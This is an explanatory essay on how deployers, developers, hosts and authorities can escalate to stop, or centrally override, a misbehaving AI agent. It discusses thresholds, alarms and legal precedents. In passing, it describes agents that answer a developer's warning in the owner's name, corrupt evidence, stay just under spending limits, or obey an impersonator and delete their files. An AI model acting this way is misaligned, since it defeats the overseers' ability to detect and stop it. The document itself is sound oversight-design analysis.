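# Escalation and central override when a deployer cannot contain a misbehaving AI system

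## Who controls a deployed AI system, and what it means to lose control

Escalation and central override are two ways of dealing with an AI system that its deployer, the organisation running it, can no longer stop or confine. Escalation means passing the incident, or the authority to act on it, to a higher level, such as the company that trained the model or a regulator. Central override means that the higher level acts in the deployer's place, with or without its consent. In public debate, both usually go by the name "kill switch", and that debate intensified in 2026 as AI systems moved from writing text to taking actions.

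An AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card is an agent. Its core is a model, a trained network that only produces output. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads that output, carries out the instructions in it and feeds the results back to the model, repeatedly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and the harness sends the email because it has access to the account. Someone who wants to stop an agent can therefore intervene in the model or the harness, and different companies often control the two.

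The deployer is the organisation that runs the system, for its own purposes or its customers'. The developer trained the model and, if it also hosts the model, decides who may use it. The compute host owns the machines. Other writers divide these roles differently. The European Union's AI Act calls the maker of an AI system its "provider" and defines the deployer as whoever uses the system "under its authority". *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, adopts that phrase from the Act. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) separates the company that supplies the model from the one that builds a system on it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, use "deployer" only for firms that adapt a model for a particular use, and call the organisation that operates the model the "user".

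### A purchasing agent on a Saturday night

In an invented example, a joinery firm with nine employees has an agent that reorders timber, hinges and varnish. A freelance contractor built the agent. The firm rents the model from a large developer and the server that runs the harness from a cloud company. Late one Saturday, the agent starts placing orders that nobody authorised. The owner sees the payment alerts on her phone and closes the firm's main purchasing account, but the orders continue because the agent also has logins for several suppliers who sell to the firm on credit. Only the contractor has the passwords for the server and for the firm's account with the developer, and he is not answering his phone.

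### What each level can see and switch off

The owner, as deployer, knows what the agent was supposed to buy, and nobody above her does. In principle she also has the most precise controls. A deployer can revoke an agent's credentials, cut its network access or shut down the server that runs the harness. The security specialists in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend preparing for this by giving each agent its own identity, separate from the person who launched it, along with permissions for its own task only and credentials that expire. They also suggest routing its traffic through a gateway where staff can watch for sudden spikes in activity. The joinery firm did none of this, so its owner has a closed account and no working way to stop the agent.

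Even a well-prepared deployer has limited control over an agent. Perez points out that when the agent loses one tool, the harness may retry, substitute another tool or take a different route, and someone can restart a stopped harness on another server. The deployer also cannot withdraw the model, which remains available to everyone else who pays for it.

The developer can end the firm's access to the model, after which the harness receives no new instructions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which the company hosting the model logs the input and output of each call, with the time, session and account, but does not see the agent's tools, the software around the model or the actions that follow. On the Saturday night in question, the developer's log would show a series of plausible purchase requests from a customer whose agent makes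 such requests every day. After the developer suspends the account, tool calls already issued may still finish, and orders already placed remain in effect. Perez calls such effects the "blind spot" of a stop because no halt at any point in the system undoes them.

A complaint from outside does not help the developer much either. A supplier who receives strange orders can describe them, but cannot say which model or account they came from. Chocron and colleagues give the example of the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and four days later, as Perez recounts, OpenAI traced it to its own test agents. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a distinctive string, such as an unusual reference code, in something the agent will read, then asking the model's host to search its logs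 for that string within a narrow window of time. This works only if a company other than the deployer hosts the model. If the deployer runs a downloaded copy on its own machines, no outside host has logs to search or an account to suspend.

Better logging would not cure the developer's ignorance of its customers' circumstances. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is combined with particular tools and surroundings. Reed and colleagues find the reverse problem in organisations that use the system, which understand the use but may not know about failure modes the developer has already found. They conclude that no single actor has a complete picture.

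A compute host mostly sees how much computing each customer uses. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early framework for responding to AI incidents, noted that cloud companies charge by the chip-hour and so could report each customer's usage with no extra work. But usage reveals little about what a system is doing, because a server ordering four thousand hinges uses about as many chip-hours as one ordering forty. The host's controls are also coarse. The same framework suggested that a host may be able to remove a model from use entirely, while only the developer can restrict particular features. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) described compute hosts as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators, but it focused on customers whose computing passes thresholds relevant to the most advanced models, and the joinery firm's server would fall far below those thresholds.

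According to Perez, there is also usually more than one host, because the harness and the model run on different firms' servers. Shutting down the harness's server leaves the model available to everyone else, while shutting down the model's servers cuts off all its users and leaves the harness running. Cutting the electricity is cruder still, since it may corrupt the logs that investigators need and does not reverse any effects outside the system.

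A national authority learns of an incident from victims, company reports and its own agencies. It usually has no direct control over the system, so it has to order someone who does to act, and how that party carries out the order depends on what its controls can do. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The law on which authorities may give such orders, and to whom, is sparse and scattered.

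International bodies have even less control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, notes that companies often deploy systems developed in another country, and that the harm may occur in a third. Yet of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed, none of the international ones contains a binding requirement to stop anything. The nearest precedent he offers is the response to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, which coordinates the internet's naming system, brought together antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers to contain it. According to a participant, the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

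### Not noticing, not being able, not being willing

To a central authority, deployers that have lost control of an AI system look much the same whatever the reason, because the harm continues and nobody responds. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) offers a way to tell the reasons apart. It describes control as a loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it and intervening, in which each function can fail separately. The paper covers control in general and does not classify deployers this way, but the scheme applies well to them.

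If the owner of the joinery firm had gone to bed early, she would not have noticed the system misbehaving. Sensing would have failed, and a higher level might have needed only to send a message that woke her. In fact, she has noticed and decided to act, but she cannot intervene because she lacks a password. She would welcome help, and a developer that suspended her account would be acting with her consent.

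A deployer may also be unwilling to act. It may believe the orders are legitimate, or it may be making money from them. Perez remarks that whoever profits from continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it. Even a deployer acting in good faith may not intervene. He cites a Flight Safety Foundation study of pilots on unstable landing approaches, who can and must abandon the landing and go around under the rules, but do so in only about 3% of cases. When the deployer is unwilling, the higher level is overriding it rather than helping it, and needs some authority to do so.

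At eleven on a Saturday night, a developer whose email has gone unanswered can't easily tell which of these deployers it is dealing with.

### Whose control is lost

Writers on AI use "loss of control" for events as small as the joinery firm's and as large as the end of human civilisation. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner who called the term "poorly defined to date", and adds that a chatbot getting round one of its guardrails technically counts as loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared the definitions in the literature and found them too diverse to yield a common one. They differ, for example, on whether anyone could regain control afterwards.

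The broadest usage comes from safety engineering. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method from safety-critical industries in which a controller must keep a system within set bounds, and control is lost once the system operates outside them. By that standard, the joinery firm lost control with the first unauthorised order, before anyone tried to intervene. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models refers instead to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", without specifying which humans.

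Bengio and colleagues define loss of control far more strictly, as one or more general-purpose AI systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They treat this as a hypothesised scenario, distinct from the unintended behaviour of present systems. Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the strict definition to confine its planning to catastrophic cases. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risk, has tried to connect the looser and stricter definitions with a scale, which *Signals in the Noise* summarises. "Deviation" covers harm without national-level consequences, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that is difficult but not impossible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent.

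Chin and colleagues point out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one. The joinery firm has lost control of its purchasing agent, but the developer still controls the model and could end the episode by suspending one account. This counts as a deviation on Apollo's scale, but not as a loss of control under the strict definition. Escalation makes sense only when the deployer has lost control and someone else still has it, because once the strict definition applies, nobody is left to escalate to.

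### Four questions about any stop

Perez objects to the phrase "kill switch" because it makes stopping sound like a component that an engineer could add. He treats it as an institution, and breaks it down into four questions:

1. What can anyone technically interrupt, at which point, how fast, and with what damage to others? He calls this the technical affordances.
2. Who may order the interruption, under what conditions, and over whose objection? This is interruption authority.
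3. What evidence suffices to justify it? These are the epistemic triggers.
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it? This is epistemic standing.

All four questions are easy to answer for an escalator's stop button. The machine halts at once and usually safely, anyone present may press the button, the danger is in plain view, and nobody needs training to recognise it. Perez finds that none of these answers holds for AI agents. The developer, deployer and infrastructure company can each stop part of the system, but none can stop all of it. The regulated firm largely judges for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, and the system may be able to corrupt that evidence.

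In the joinery firm's case, the power to stop the agent, the right to stop it and the best evidence that something is wrong may each belong to a different party, even though the stakes are small. The developer could switch the agent off within seconds but has no particular reason to think it should. The owner has every right to stop her own agent, but she has no switch. The best evidence may come from a clerk at the hardware supplier, who opens the order book on Sunday morning and finds an order for four thousand hinges from a workshop of nine people. In almost every legal instrument on AI that Perez examined, the law acts on knowledge that comes from the regulated firm, so what the clerk knows would not count.

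## When a higher level should take over: the reasoning

A developer that can switch off a customer's agent within seconds still needs a reason to do so. If it suspended every account whose agent looked odd, it would stop many agents that were working properly and rarely find out how much trouble it had caused. The developer should therefore start with a presumption in the deployer's favour and take over only when there are reasons that outweigh it.

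### Why the deployer normally decides

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to take it well. The Treaty on European Union applies it by letting the Union act outside its exclusive fields only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the Union, because of the scale or effects of the action, can achieve it better. For AI systems, this means that override is justified only if the deployer has failed and the higher level can improve matters. A developer that can only cut off a whole hospital might do more harm than the agent it was trying to stop.

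The deployer usually knows best how much harm a stop would do. A hospital might use one account with a developer both to draft letters and to sort emergency patients by urgency. Losing the account for an afternoon would mean extra typing in one department and possibly deaths in another, and the developer would have trouble telling the two uses apart. Perez adds that hospitals, banks and airlines tend to encounter AI failures before the model's provider does. He wants the law to require such organisations to maintain a minimum service when their AI systems stop, enough for a hospital to keep sorting patients or a bank to keep authorising payments. With this fallback in place, others could stop a deployer's system with less risk of serious harm if the stop turned out to be a mistake.

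Economists who model delegation reach a similar presumption through different reasoning. A manager benefits from leaving a decision to a subordinate who knows more, if the subordinate wants roughly the same outcome. The deployer of an AI system usually knows more, but whether it wants the same outcome as everyone else depends on who pays for the harm.

### What a higher level can add

When the joinery firm's agent orders too much timber, the firm pays for what it keeps. But if the firm refuses an order after the supplier has cut the boards to size, the supplier may never recover its costs. Even a deployer acting in good faith will let its agent run too long if it doesn't count such losses.

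A higher level can also see patterns that no single deployer can. Suppose that a model update makes the purchasing agents of forty small firms order slightly too much. Each owner sees one odd invoice and assumes it is chance, while the developer has the records of all forty. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue that current reporting rules miss such harm because they assess each incident alone. They designed a set of escalation criteria and applied them to ten documented incidents. One criterion groups incidents that share a root cause, an idea they took from European Union rules that require financial firms to group computer failures in the same way.

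The ten incidents included the non-consensual deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of roughly 6,700 images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate two or three on a five-level severity scale, and all the images together four or five. But when they scored the case against the scale's written descriptions, it rated no higher than three in any category of harm. Grouping the images still mattered, because a reviewer applying these criteria to each image separately would have had little reason to escalate.

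The higher level often also has stronger controls, but it may not bear the consequences of its mistakes either. A developer that suspends the joinery firm without good reason loses a few dollars of revenue, while the firm loses a day's purchasing. An official may worry more about an inquiry into a disaster he allowed than about complaints over an unnecessary shutdown.

### The "unable or unwilling" test

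International lawyers have a comparable test for when a state attacked by an armed group based in another country may strike the group there without that country's consent. *Unwilling or Unable* (Deeks, 2012) describes this test, which many governments say they apply. The victim state must find out whether the other state is willing and able to suppress the threat. It must leave the matter to that state unless that state is unwilling or unable to act, in which case it may use necessary and proportionate force against the group. Under the same test for AI, a higher level would leave a misbehaving system to its deployer unless the deployer can't or won't stop it.

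Deeks complained that hardly anyone had worked out what the "unwilling or unable" test required. In 2002, Russia used force against Chechen rebels in Georgia, saying that Georgia was unwilling or unable to suppress them. The United States publicly criticised the bombing, although it relies on the same test. Deeks studied two centuries of such incidents to work out what the test should require. In her version, a state considering force should first seek the other state's consent or cooperation. It should then consider the nature of the threat, ask the other state to deal with it and allow time for a response. It should also reasonably assess the other state's control and capacity, consider how that state proposes to deal with the threat and take account of their past dealings.

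Most of this also applies to the joinery firm on Saturday night. The developer would try to reach the owner or her contractor, describe the orders it had seen and say when it needed an answer. It would ask whether anyone at the firm had a working password, and consider any fix they proposed. The firm could expect more patience if it had dealt competently with an earlier incident.

Asking first can also backfire. In May 2011, American forces entered Pakistan without telling its government, to capture or kill Osama bin Laden. Officials suggested afterwards that advance notice might have compromised the mission. Similarly, an agent that handles its owner's email could read the developer's warning before she does and reply in her name that all is well. The developer should therefore use a channel that the agent can neither read nor answer, such as a phone number registered in advance.

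The two halves of the test call for different evidence. Article 17 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, lets the court take a case from a national system that is unwilling or unable genuinely to prosecute, and defines each word separately. Signs of unwillingness include proceedings meant to shield the suspect, unjustified delay and a lack of independence. Inability means that the national judicial system has collapsed or become unavailable, so that the state cannot, for example, obtain the accused or the evidence. A developer dealing with a live incident doesn't have the months that judges can spend examining a government's motives, but it can check whether the deployer has stopped the system by a stated time. The deployer's motives matter more afterwards, when someone has to decide who pays and whether the deployer should get its system back.

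Deeks concedes that she drew the test's factors largely from what states said in defence of their own use of force, so the factors favour states strong enough to use it. A critical post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, *The Seemingly Inexorable March of "Unwilling or Unable" Through the Academy* (2015), quotes her admission that she found no cases in which states clearly said they followed the test out of legal obligation. A contract or statute could still adopt the test for AI despite its doubtful status in international law. The bias towards the powerful is harder to avoid, and would return if developers alone wrote the criteria for overriding their customers.

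### How sure a higher level must be

Even when the owner has failed to stop her agent, the developer may not know whether anything is wrong with it. The developer has to act on a probability, and can work out how high it must be to justify stopping the agent by comparing the expected losses from stopping it with those from letting it run.

Let p be the probability that the deployer has lost control of the system. Let D be the net damage that stopping now would avoid if it has, and C the cost of a needless stop if it hasn't. The expected benefit of stopping is pD and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so the higher level should stop the system when

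pD > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + D) > C, and therefore

p > C / (C + D).

All figures in the worked examples here and below are invented. Suppose a needless stop costs the joinery firm $2,000 in late deliveries and idle time. If the firm has lost control, a stop would prevent $40,000 of losses from unwanted orders but cause the same $2,000 of disruption, so D is $38,000. The threshold is 2,000 / 40,000, or 5%. At that probability, the expected gain from stopping (5% of $38,000) equals the expected loss (95% of $2,000), at $1,900 each. A developer that waited until the probability of lost control passed 50% would therefore act much too late.

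The same formula shows how far a deployer's interests can diverge from everyone else's. If the suppliers would bear $30,000 of the $40,000 loss, stopping the agent would save the firm only $10,000 and still cost it $2,000 in disruption. The firm's threshold would then be 2,000 / 10,000, or 20%. Between 5% and 20%, it would have a financial reason to keep the agent running even though stopping it would be better for the firm and its suppliers combined. A developer that counted the damage but ignored the firm's $2,000 would err in the other direction, because its threshold would be zero and it would stop the agent on any suspicion.

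The formula's result depends on accurate inputs, and D is the easiest to inflate. If someone claims that a system could cause $2 billion of damage and a needless stop would cost $2,000, the threshold falls to one in a million, which almost any anomaly would meet. Systems capable of that much damage are usually expensive to stop as well, because many people depend on them, and an honest estimate of C should reflect that. Even so, whoever estimates D strongly influences the result and should have to defend that estimate to someone else.

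### What waiting costs

The calculation so far assumes that the higher level decides at a single moment. In practice, the higher level can wait and learn more, and the harm added by waiting depends on how fast the harm grows. For example, an agent at a payments company might start sending fraudulent invoices from customers' accounts, with each account giving it access to others. If the harm starts at $10,000 and doubles every 20 minutes, it is $10,000 × 2^(t/20) after t minutes.

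| Time of stop | What happens first | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | An engineer with authority to act reads the alert | about $28,000 |
| 75 minutes | The engineer waits 45 minutes for the deployer to reply | about $135,000 |
| 120 minutes | Lawyers spend another 45 minutes deciding who may act | $640,000 |

The two waits are equally long, but waiting for the deployer adds about $106,000 of harm and waiting for the lawyers adds about $505,000. Real harm would eventually stop doubling, because the agent would run out of accounts. Even so, the figures show why an organisation should settle questions of authority before an incident.

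Some systems act too fast for a person to intervene. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's fuel injection, where engineers set limits in advance and the control system enforces them. For the joinery firm, the equivalent might be a cap that freezes all purchasing once the agent has spent $3,000 in a night. Such limits suit narrow tasks, because their designers have to specify the relevant situations beforehand. A spending cap would not stop an agent from buying the wrong hinges if it stayed under the limit. An automatic stop also has to leave the system in a safe state. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that pulls over after a fault and waits for instructions. This works only if someone is there to notice, and a delivery service may run the same car with nobody inside.

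When there is time for a human to decide, granting authority in advance removes the lawyers' 45-minute delay. A contract can allow the developer to suspend an account under stated conditions and name the engineer who may do it. Perez goes further and proposes a plan, made before deployment, that would bind every party whose cooperation is needed to stop the system. He also discusses proposals for computer chips that would run only with a periodically renewed authorisation, so that a system would stop unless somebody acted to keep it going. The joinery firm could try a simple version by having its agent halt every Friday until the owner confirmed that it should continue, although it would sometimes stay halted because she forgot to confirm.

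The same kind of arithmetic can help set a deadline for the deployer's reply. Suppose that 30 minutes into the payments incident the engineer puts the probability of lost control at 10%, and that a needless stop would cost $5,000. A reply that settled the matter would be worth at most $4,500, because it has a 90% chance of preventing a needless stop. Waiting 20 minutes for it adds an expected $2,800 of harm, and waiting 40 minutes adds $8,500. The wait stops being worthwhile after about 27 minutes, and sooner if the deployer may not reply at all. A deployer that hasn't replied by then should lose the decision, though it can still ask for a restart later. The deadline can be longer when the harm would come later. If an agent's orders ship only on Monday morning, for example, its owner could have most of Sunday to answer.

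Deployers can also slow the harm down. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay before some high-risk actions become irreversible, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping a deleted file recoverable. Someone who discovers the problem an hour late could then still undo much of it. Perez would limit the requirement to actions whose potential harm justifies the delay, and make exceptions where delay is itself dangerous.

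### Why one alarm is rarely enough

Speed would be less of a problem if alarms were reliable. Suppose that each day deployers lose control of one in every 100,000 running agents, and that a monitor detects 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm for 1% of the other agents. For every 100,000 agents, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and one real one.

This monitor is decent, since an alarm raises the probability of lost control about 95-fold. But lost control is so rare that the probability still only reaches about 0.1%, far below the joinery firm's threshold of 5%. If a developer stopped an agent like the joinery firm's at every alarm, the needless stops would cost customers about $2 million and the necessary ones would save about $36,000. The staff would also become less attentive. Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue among the ways human supervision fails, and a team that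 has just dismissed 900 alarms is unlikely to give the next one its full attention.

A drastic measure therefore needs more evidence than the alarm alone. In this example, the developer would need a second sign that is at least 55 times as likely to appear in a real case as in a false alarm. If suppliers complained in 90% of real cases and after 1% of false alarms, an alarm and a complaint would together raise the probability that the case is real to about 8%, enough to justify a stop. The developer would then make about ten needless stops per 100,000 deployment-days instead of 1,000.

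Confirmation has to come from an independent source. A second monitor that reads the same logs would repeat many of the first one's mistakes, and an agent that had altered the logs would fool both. A supplier's clerk who received an order for four thousand hinges is a more useful source because she has her own record of it. A deployer's silence is weaker evidence, since many deployers with well-behaved agents also don't answer the phone on a Saturday night. Silence helps show that the deployer can't or won't act, but whether the agent is dangerous is a separate question.

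A single alarm can justify a cheap precaution. Suppose the developer could hold all orders above $500 for an hour, which would cost a firm $20 if its agent was working properly and prevent $30,000 of losses if the agent was misbehaving. The hold would be justified if the probability of misbehavior was above 20 / 30,000, or about 0.07%, and after one alarm the probability is just above that. This is why a graduated response permits mild measures on weak evidence but requires stronger evidence for more severe ones.

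Gomez and colleagues would go further for a few kinds of event, escalating immediately, without waiting for confirmed harm, if a model helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if its weights leaked, or if its developer lost control of it. Their precedent is the International Health Regulations, under which a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. They would justify acting early when there is little time to intervene, inaction would probably lead to severe and irreversible harm, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. In their scheme, these events trigger international coordination, which is much less disruptive than a shutdown, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence.

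Gomez and colleagues also point out that the mere presence of harm could never work as a trigger. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on the presence of such harm would be on all the time, and nobody could act on it. Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of harm, much as financial firms monitor losses from fraud. Their exercise cannot show how many false alarms any of these triggers would raise, because they tried their criteria only on events already recorded as incidents and not on ordinary days.

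### What a conditional power must specify

A higher level that may override a deployer only under stated conditions holds a conditional power. Perez sets out what an emergency order to the companies that run AI infrastructure should contain, and most of his requirements would suit a private contract too. A workable power needs at least six provisions:

1. The trigger. For the joinery firm, this might be spending at five times the usual rate, a complaint from a supplier and no answer from the registered phone number within 30 minutes.
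2. The holder. The power should belong to a named role that someone fills at all hours, and the person who orders a stop need not be the one who carries it out. Perez would let a regulator order a private company to use a control that the law requires the company to maintain.
3. The permitted measures. These should start with the least disruptive one likely to work. Perez wants each order to identify the activity it stops and to limit the disruption to other users.
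4. The time limit. Under Perez's proposal, an order would expire after a short period unless the authority showed afresh that it was necessary. The United States Clean Air Act, which he cites for comparison, allows the environmental regulator to issue emergency orders lasting up to 60 days. A purchasing agent would call for hours.
5. The review. The deployer should be able to challenge the stop promptly before someone who did not order it, and the order should give reasons so that there is something to challenge.
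6. The restart conditions. The order should say what the deployer has to show before the system runs again, and who certifies that it has done so.

Such limits on emergency powers have a long history. In the Roman republic, a consul could name a dictator to deal with a crisis, but the dictator held office for six months at most.

Deciding how precisely to write the trigger is difficult. In discussing the use of force, Deeks weighs a detailed rule against a loose standard such as "unwilling or unable". With a detailed rule, everyone knows in advance what is lawful. But detailed rules are harder to agree on, cover some innocent cases and miss some guilty ones, and let people behave badly right up to the line. A capable agent that learned its spending limit could do the same. Deeks still prefers more detail where the body reviewing the decision is weak, because it leaves the decision-maker less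 discretion. For AI systems, numerical limits seem best suited to automatic holds, which do little harm when they are wrong. A full shutdown calls for more judgement and a reviewer with the power to reverse it.

### Abuse, capture and careless deployers

The power to stop other people's systems can be abused. A government could use it against a newspaper or an opposition party that relied on an AI system, and a developer could suspend a customer that had become a competitor. Abuse is harder when orders require written reasons, allow only a narrow list of measures, expire automatically, and are carried out by someone other than the person who gave them. But review after the fact may come too late for a business that has lost its busiest week, and an authority can repeatedly renew a short order. Making the holder of the power compensate deployers for needless stops would help, because the holder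 would then have to count C as well as D, but it would do little to deter a government that was willing to pay.

An attacker might also capture the switch. If it could halt 10,000 firms like the joinery, at a cost of $2,000 each, the attacker could use it to do $20 million of damage at once. Perez recounts how investigators in 2017 found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. He also describes an AI agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. On the stranger's instructions, the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

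Perez proposes authenticating every stop command, checking that the sender may order that particular measure, and running both checks outside the agent. It also helps if the stop channel can only stop things, because a thief could then interrupt the joinery firm's agent but not take over its accounts. Dividing the switch among several holders reduces what a thief can gain from any one of them, but it makes a legitimate stop slower to coordinate, and in a fast incident the delay allows more harm. The right balance depends on whether attackers or runaway agents are more likely to cause harm, and it may differ between a joinery and a power grid.

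Deployers may also grow careless if they expect a rescue, a problem familiar to regulators who take over failing banks. Suppose that a working stop control would cost the joinery firm $600 a year, and that without one the firm has a 2% chance each year of losing control of its agent. If the firm would lose $40,000 when that happened, the expected loss is $800 a year, and the control is worth buying. If the firm expects the developer to step in and limit the loss to $10,000, the expected loss falls to $200 a year, and the firm doesn't buy the control.

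The developer could charge for the rescue. In this example, any charge above $20,000 would make the control worth buying again, but a nine-person firm might be unable to pay it. Manheim and Homewood also warn that firms have incentives to hide failures, or at least to avoid looking hard for them, and a large bill would give deployers another reason to delay calling for help. The developer would do better to require proof of a working stop control before giving an agent access to a payment card, and to keep any charge for the rescue small enough that the owner still calls.

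## Stopping plants, railways and trading systems

Several industries have long had to decide who may stop a running machine, and on what evidence. Perez sorts their answers into four paradigms. In a simple stop, such as an escalator's, anyone nearby can see the danger and halt the machine. In a sequenced shutdown, such as a chemical plant's, the parts of the process must stop in a set order. In a networked stop, such as a railway's, halting one machine affects the others around it. The paradigm for AI agents is the distributed stop, in which several organisations each control only part of the system. He adds that only in this paradigm might the system itself work against the stop. Real cases can combine several paradigms, as automated trading does.

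### Escalators

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on Boston press reports, describes surveillance video of more than a dozen people passing him over the next 22 minutes. Two of them briefly tried to help, but nobody pressed the red stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

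Nobody needed a password, permission or special knowledge to save him. The station's inspector had started work at 4:45 and was going through the opening checklist. Even when everyone has access to a stop, someone still needs to have the duty to watch and use it.

Pressing the emergency button is also risky, because the abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. For ordinary halts, some escalators have a "glide stop" that slows them gently over about a metre and a half. Perez notes that when anyone may press the button, it may be impossible to trace who was responsible for a needless stop. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its emergency buttons because it feared pranksters would injure people, and put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by caught clothing. London instead fines people who use emergency equipment without reasonable cause.

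After McCluskey's death, Boston's transit authority ran a campaign about the stop buttons. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reported that in late July 2026 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing and another rider pressed the stop button. Perez said this took about two minutes. The woman escaped with a hand injury. The rescuer was the person just ahead of her, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026), and might have pressed the button without the campaign, so this one rescue can't prove that the campaign worked.

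### Process plants

Cutting the power to a chemical plant could cause the release it was meant to prevent. For example, a reactor might lose its cooling pumps while the chemicals inside kept reacting. Trained operators therefore shut a plant down in a fixed order, following written procedures.

Perez describes several layers of protection behind a plant's operators. If an operator fails to deal with an alarm and a measurement such as pressure crosses a threshold, an automatic system opens or closes valves until the plant reaches a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment back up that system. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also moves the plant towards its safe state, so a broken wire causes a shutdown rather than preventing one. Computer chips that stop unless someone renews their authorisation would work on the same principle.

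Engineers who design factory machinery distinguish between three kinds of stop, which the international standard IEC 60204-1 calls categories 0, 1 and 2:

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once | A bandsaw loses power and its blade coasts to a halt |
| 1 | The machine halts under control, then the power goes off | The saw's motor brakes the blade before losing power |
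| 2 | The machine halts under control and the power stays on | A robot arm stops moving but keeps holding up a heavy door |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, because a machine that still has power can start moving again.

Revoking an AI agent's credentials resembles a category 0 stop. It is quick but may leave work half done, for example with a payment sent but not recorded in the accounts. In a category 1 stop, the harness would cancel or finish the agent's scheduled tasks before the agent lost access. This requires a working harness and takes time, so it would be a poor choice if the agent could use the delay to do more harm. A developer that can only suspend an account can't carry out a category 1 stop.

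United States law leaves the emergency shutdown of a hazardous plant to "qualified operators" and gives other workers only the right to refuse work that they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the operator in charge the authority to order one. This lets the people nearest the danger report what they see without letting each of them start a shutdown, which is itself risky. The clerk who received the joinery firm's order for four thousand hinges could have a similar right to report the order to the developer, and someone there could be required to investigate.

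Outside authorities usually act more slowly. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court to close it, and the law requires the court to let the plant stop "in a safe and orderly manner".

All of this depends on somebody recognising the signal, and an alarm that usually has a harmless cause is easy to misread. One night in November 2014, high-pressure alarms sounded at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Liquid had often collected in the vent pipes over the years, and the staff, who believed it was mostly water, blamed it for the alarms. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

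### Railways

A train that stops on the line becomes an obstacle to the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898, which Perez consulted, therefore required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and clip small explosive charges to the rail on the way. A driver who set one off had to stop and then go forward cautiously. If he received no further signal, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

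Passengers have less control over trains than over escalators. On the London Underground, pulling the emergency alarm applies the brakes only if some part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with the problem more easily. *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how this sensible rule stopped a Central line train in an awkward place on 25 August 2013.

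Platform staff at Notting Hill Gate reported a burning smell coming from the train. The two line controllers, who manage the service from a central room, had 73 seconds to radio the driver before he left the next station, Holland Park. They were changing shifts, and neither called him. At about 18:35, as the train pulled out of Holland Park with smoke on board, a passenger pulled the alarm. The train stopped after about five metres, with the front of its leading car in the tunnel and the rest of the train still at the platform.

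The rules required the driver to investigate before opening the doors because part of the train was in the tunnel, where passengers could step out next to a live rail. If the whole train had been at the platform, he would have had to open the doors first. When he asked over the intercom what was wrong, passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. More alarms sounded in other cars, and he took them for the same alarm repeating. He then left his cab without a radio. The controllers could see on their screens that people were climbing out of the train, and tried repeatedly to call him.

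The first passenger climbed out between two cars 100 seconds after the train stopped, and about a dozen others followed, including children. After roughly three minutes, a manager opened one set of doors from the platform. The driver opened the other doors at the platform about a minute later.

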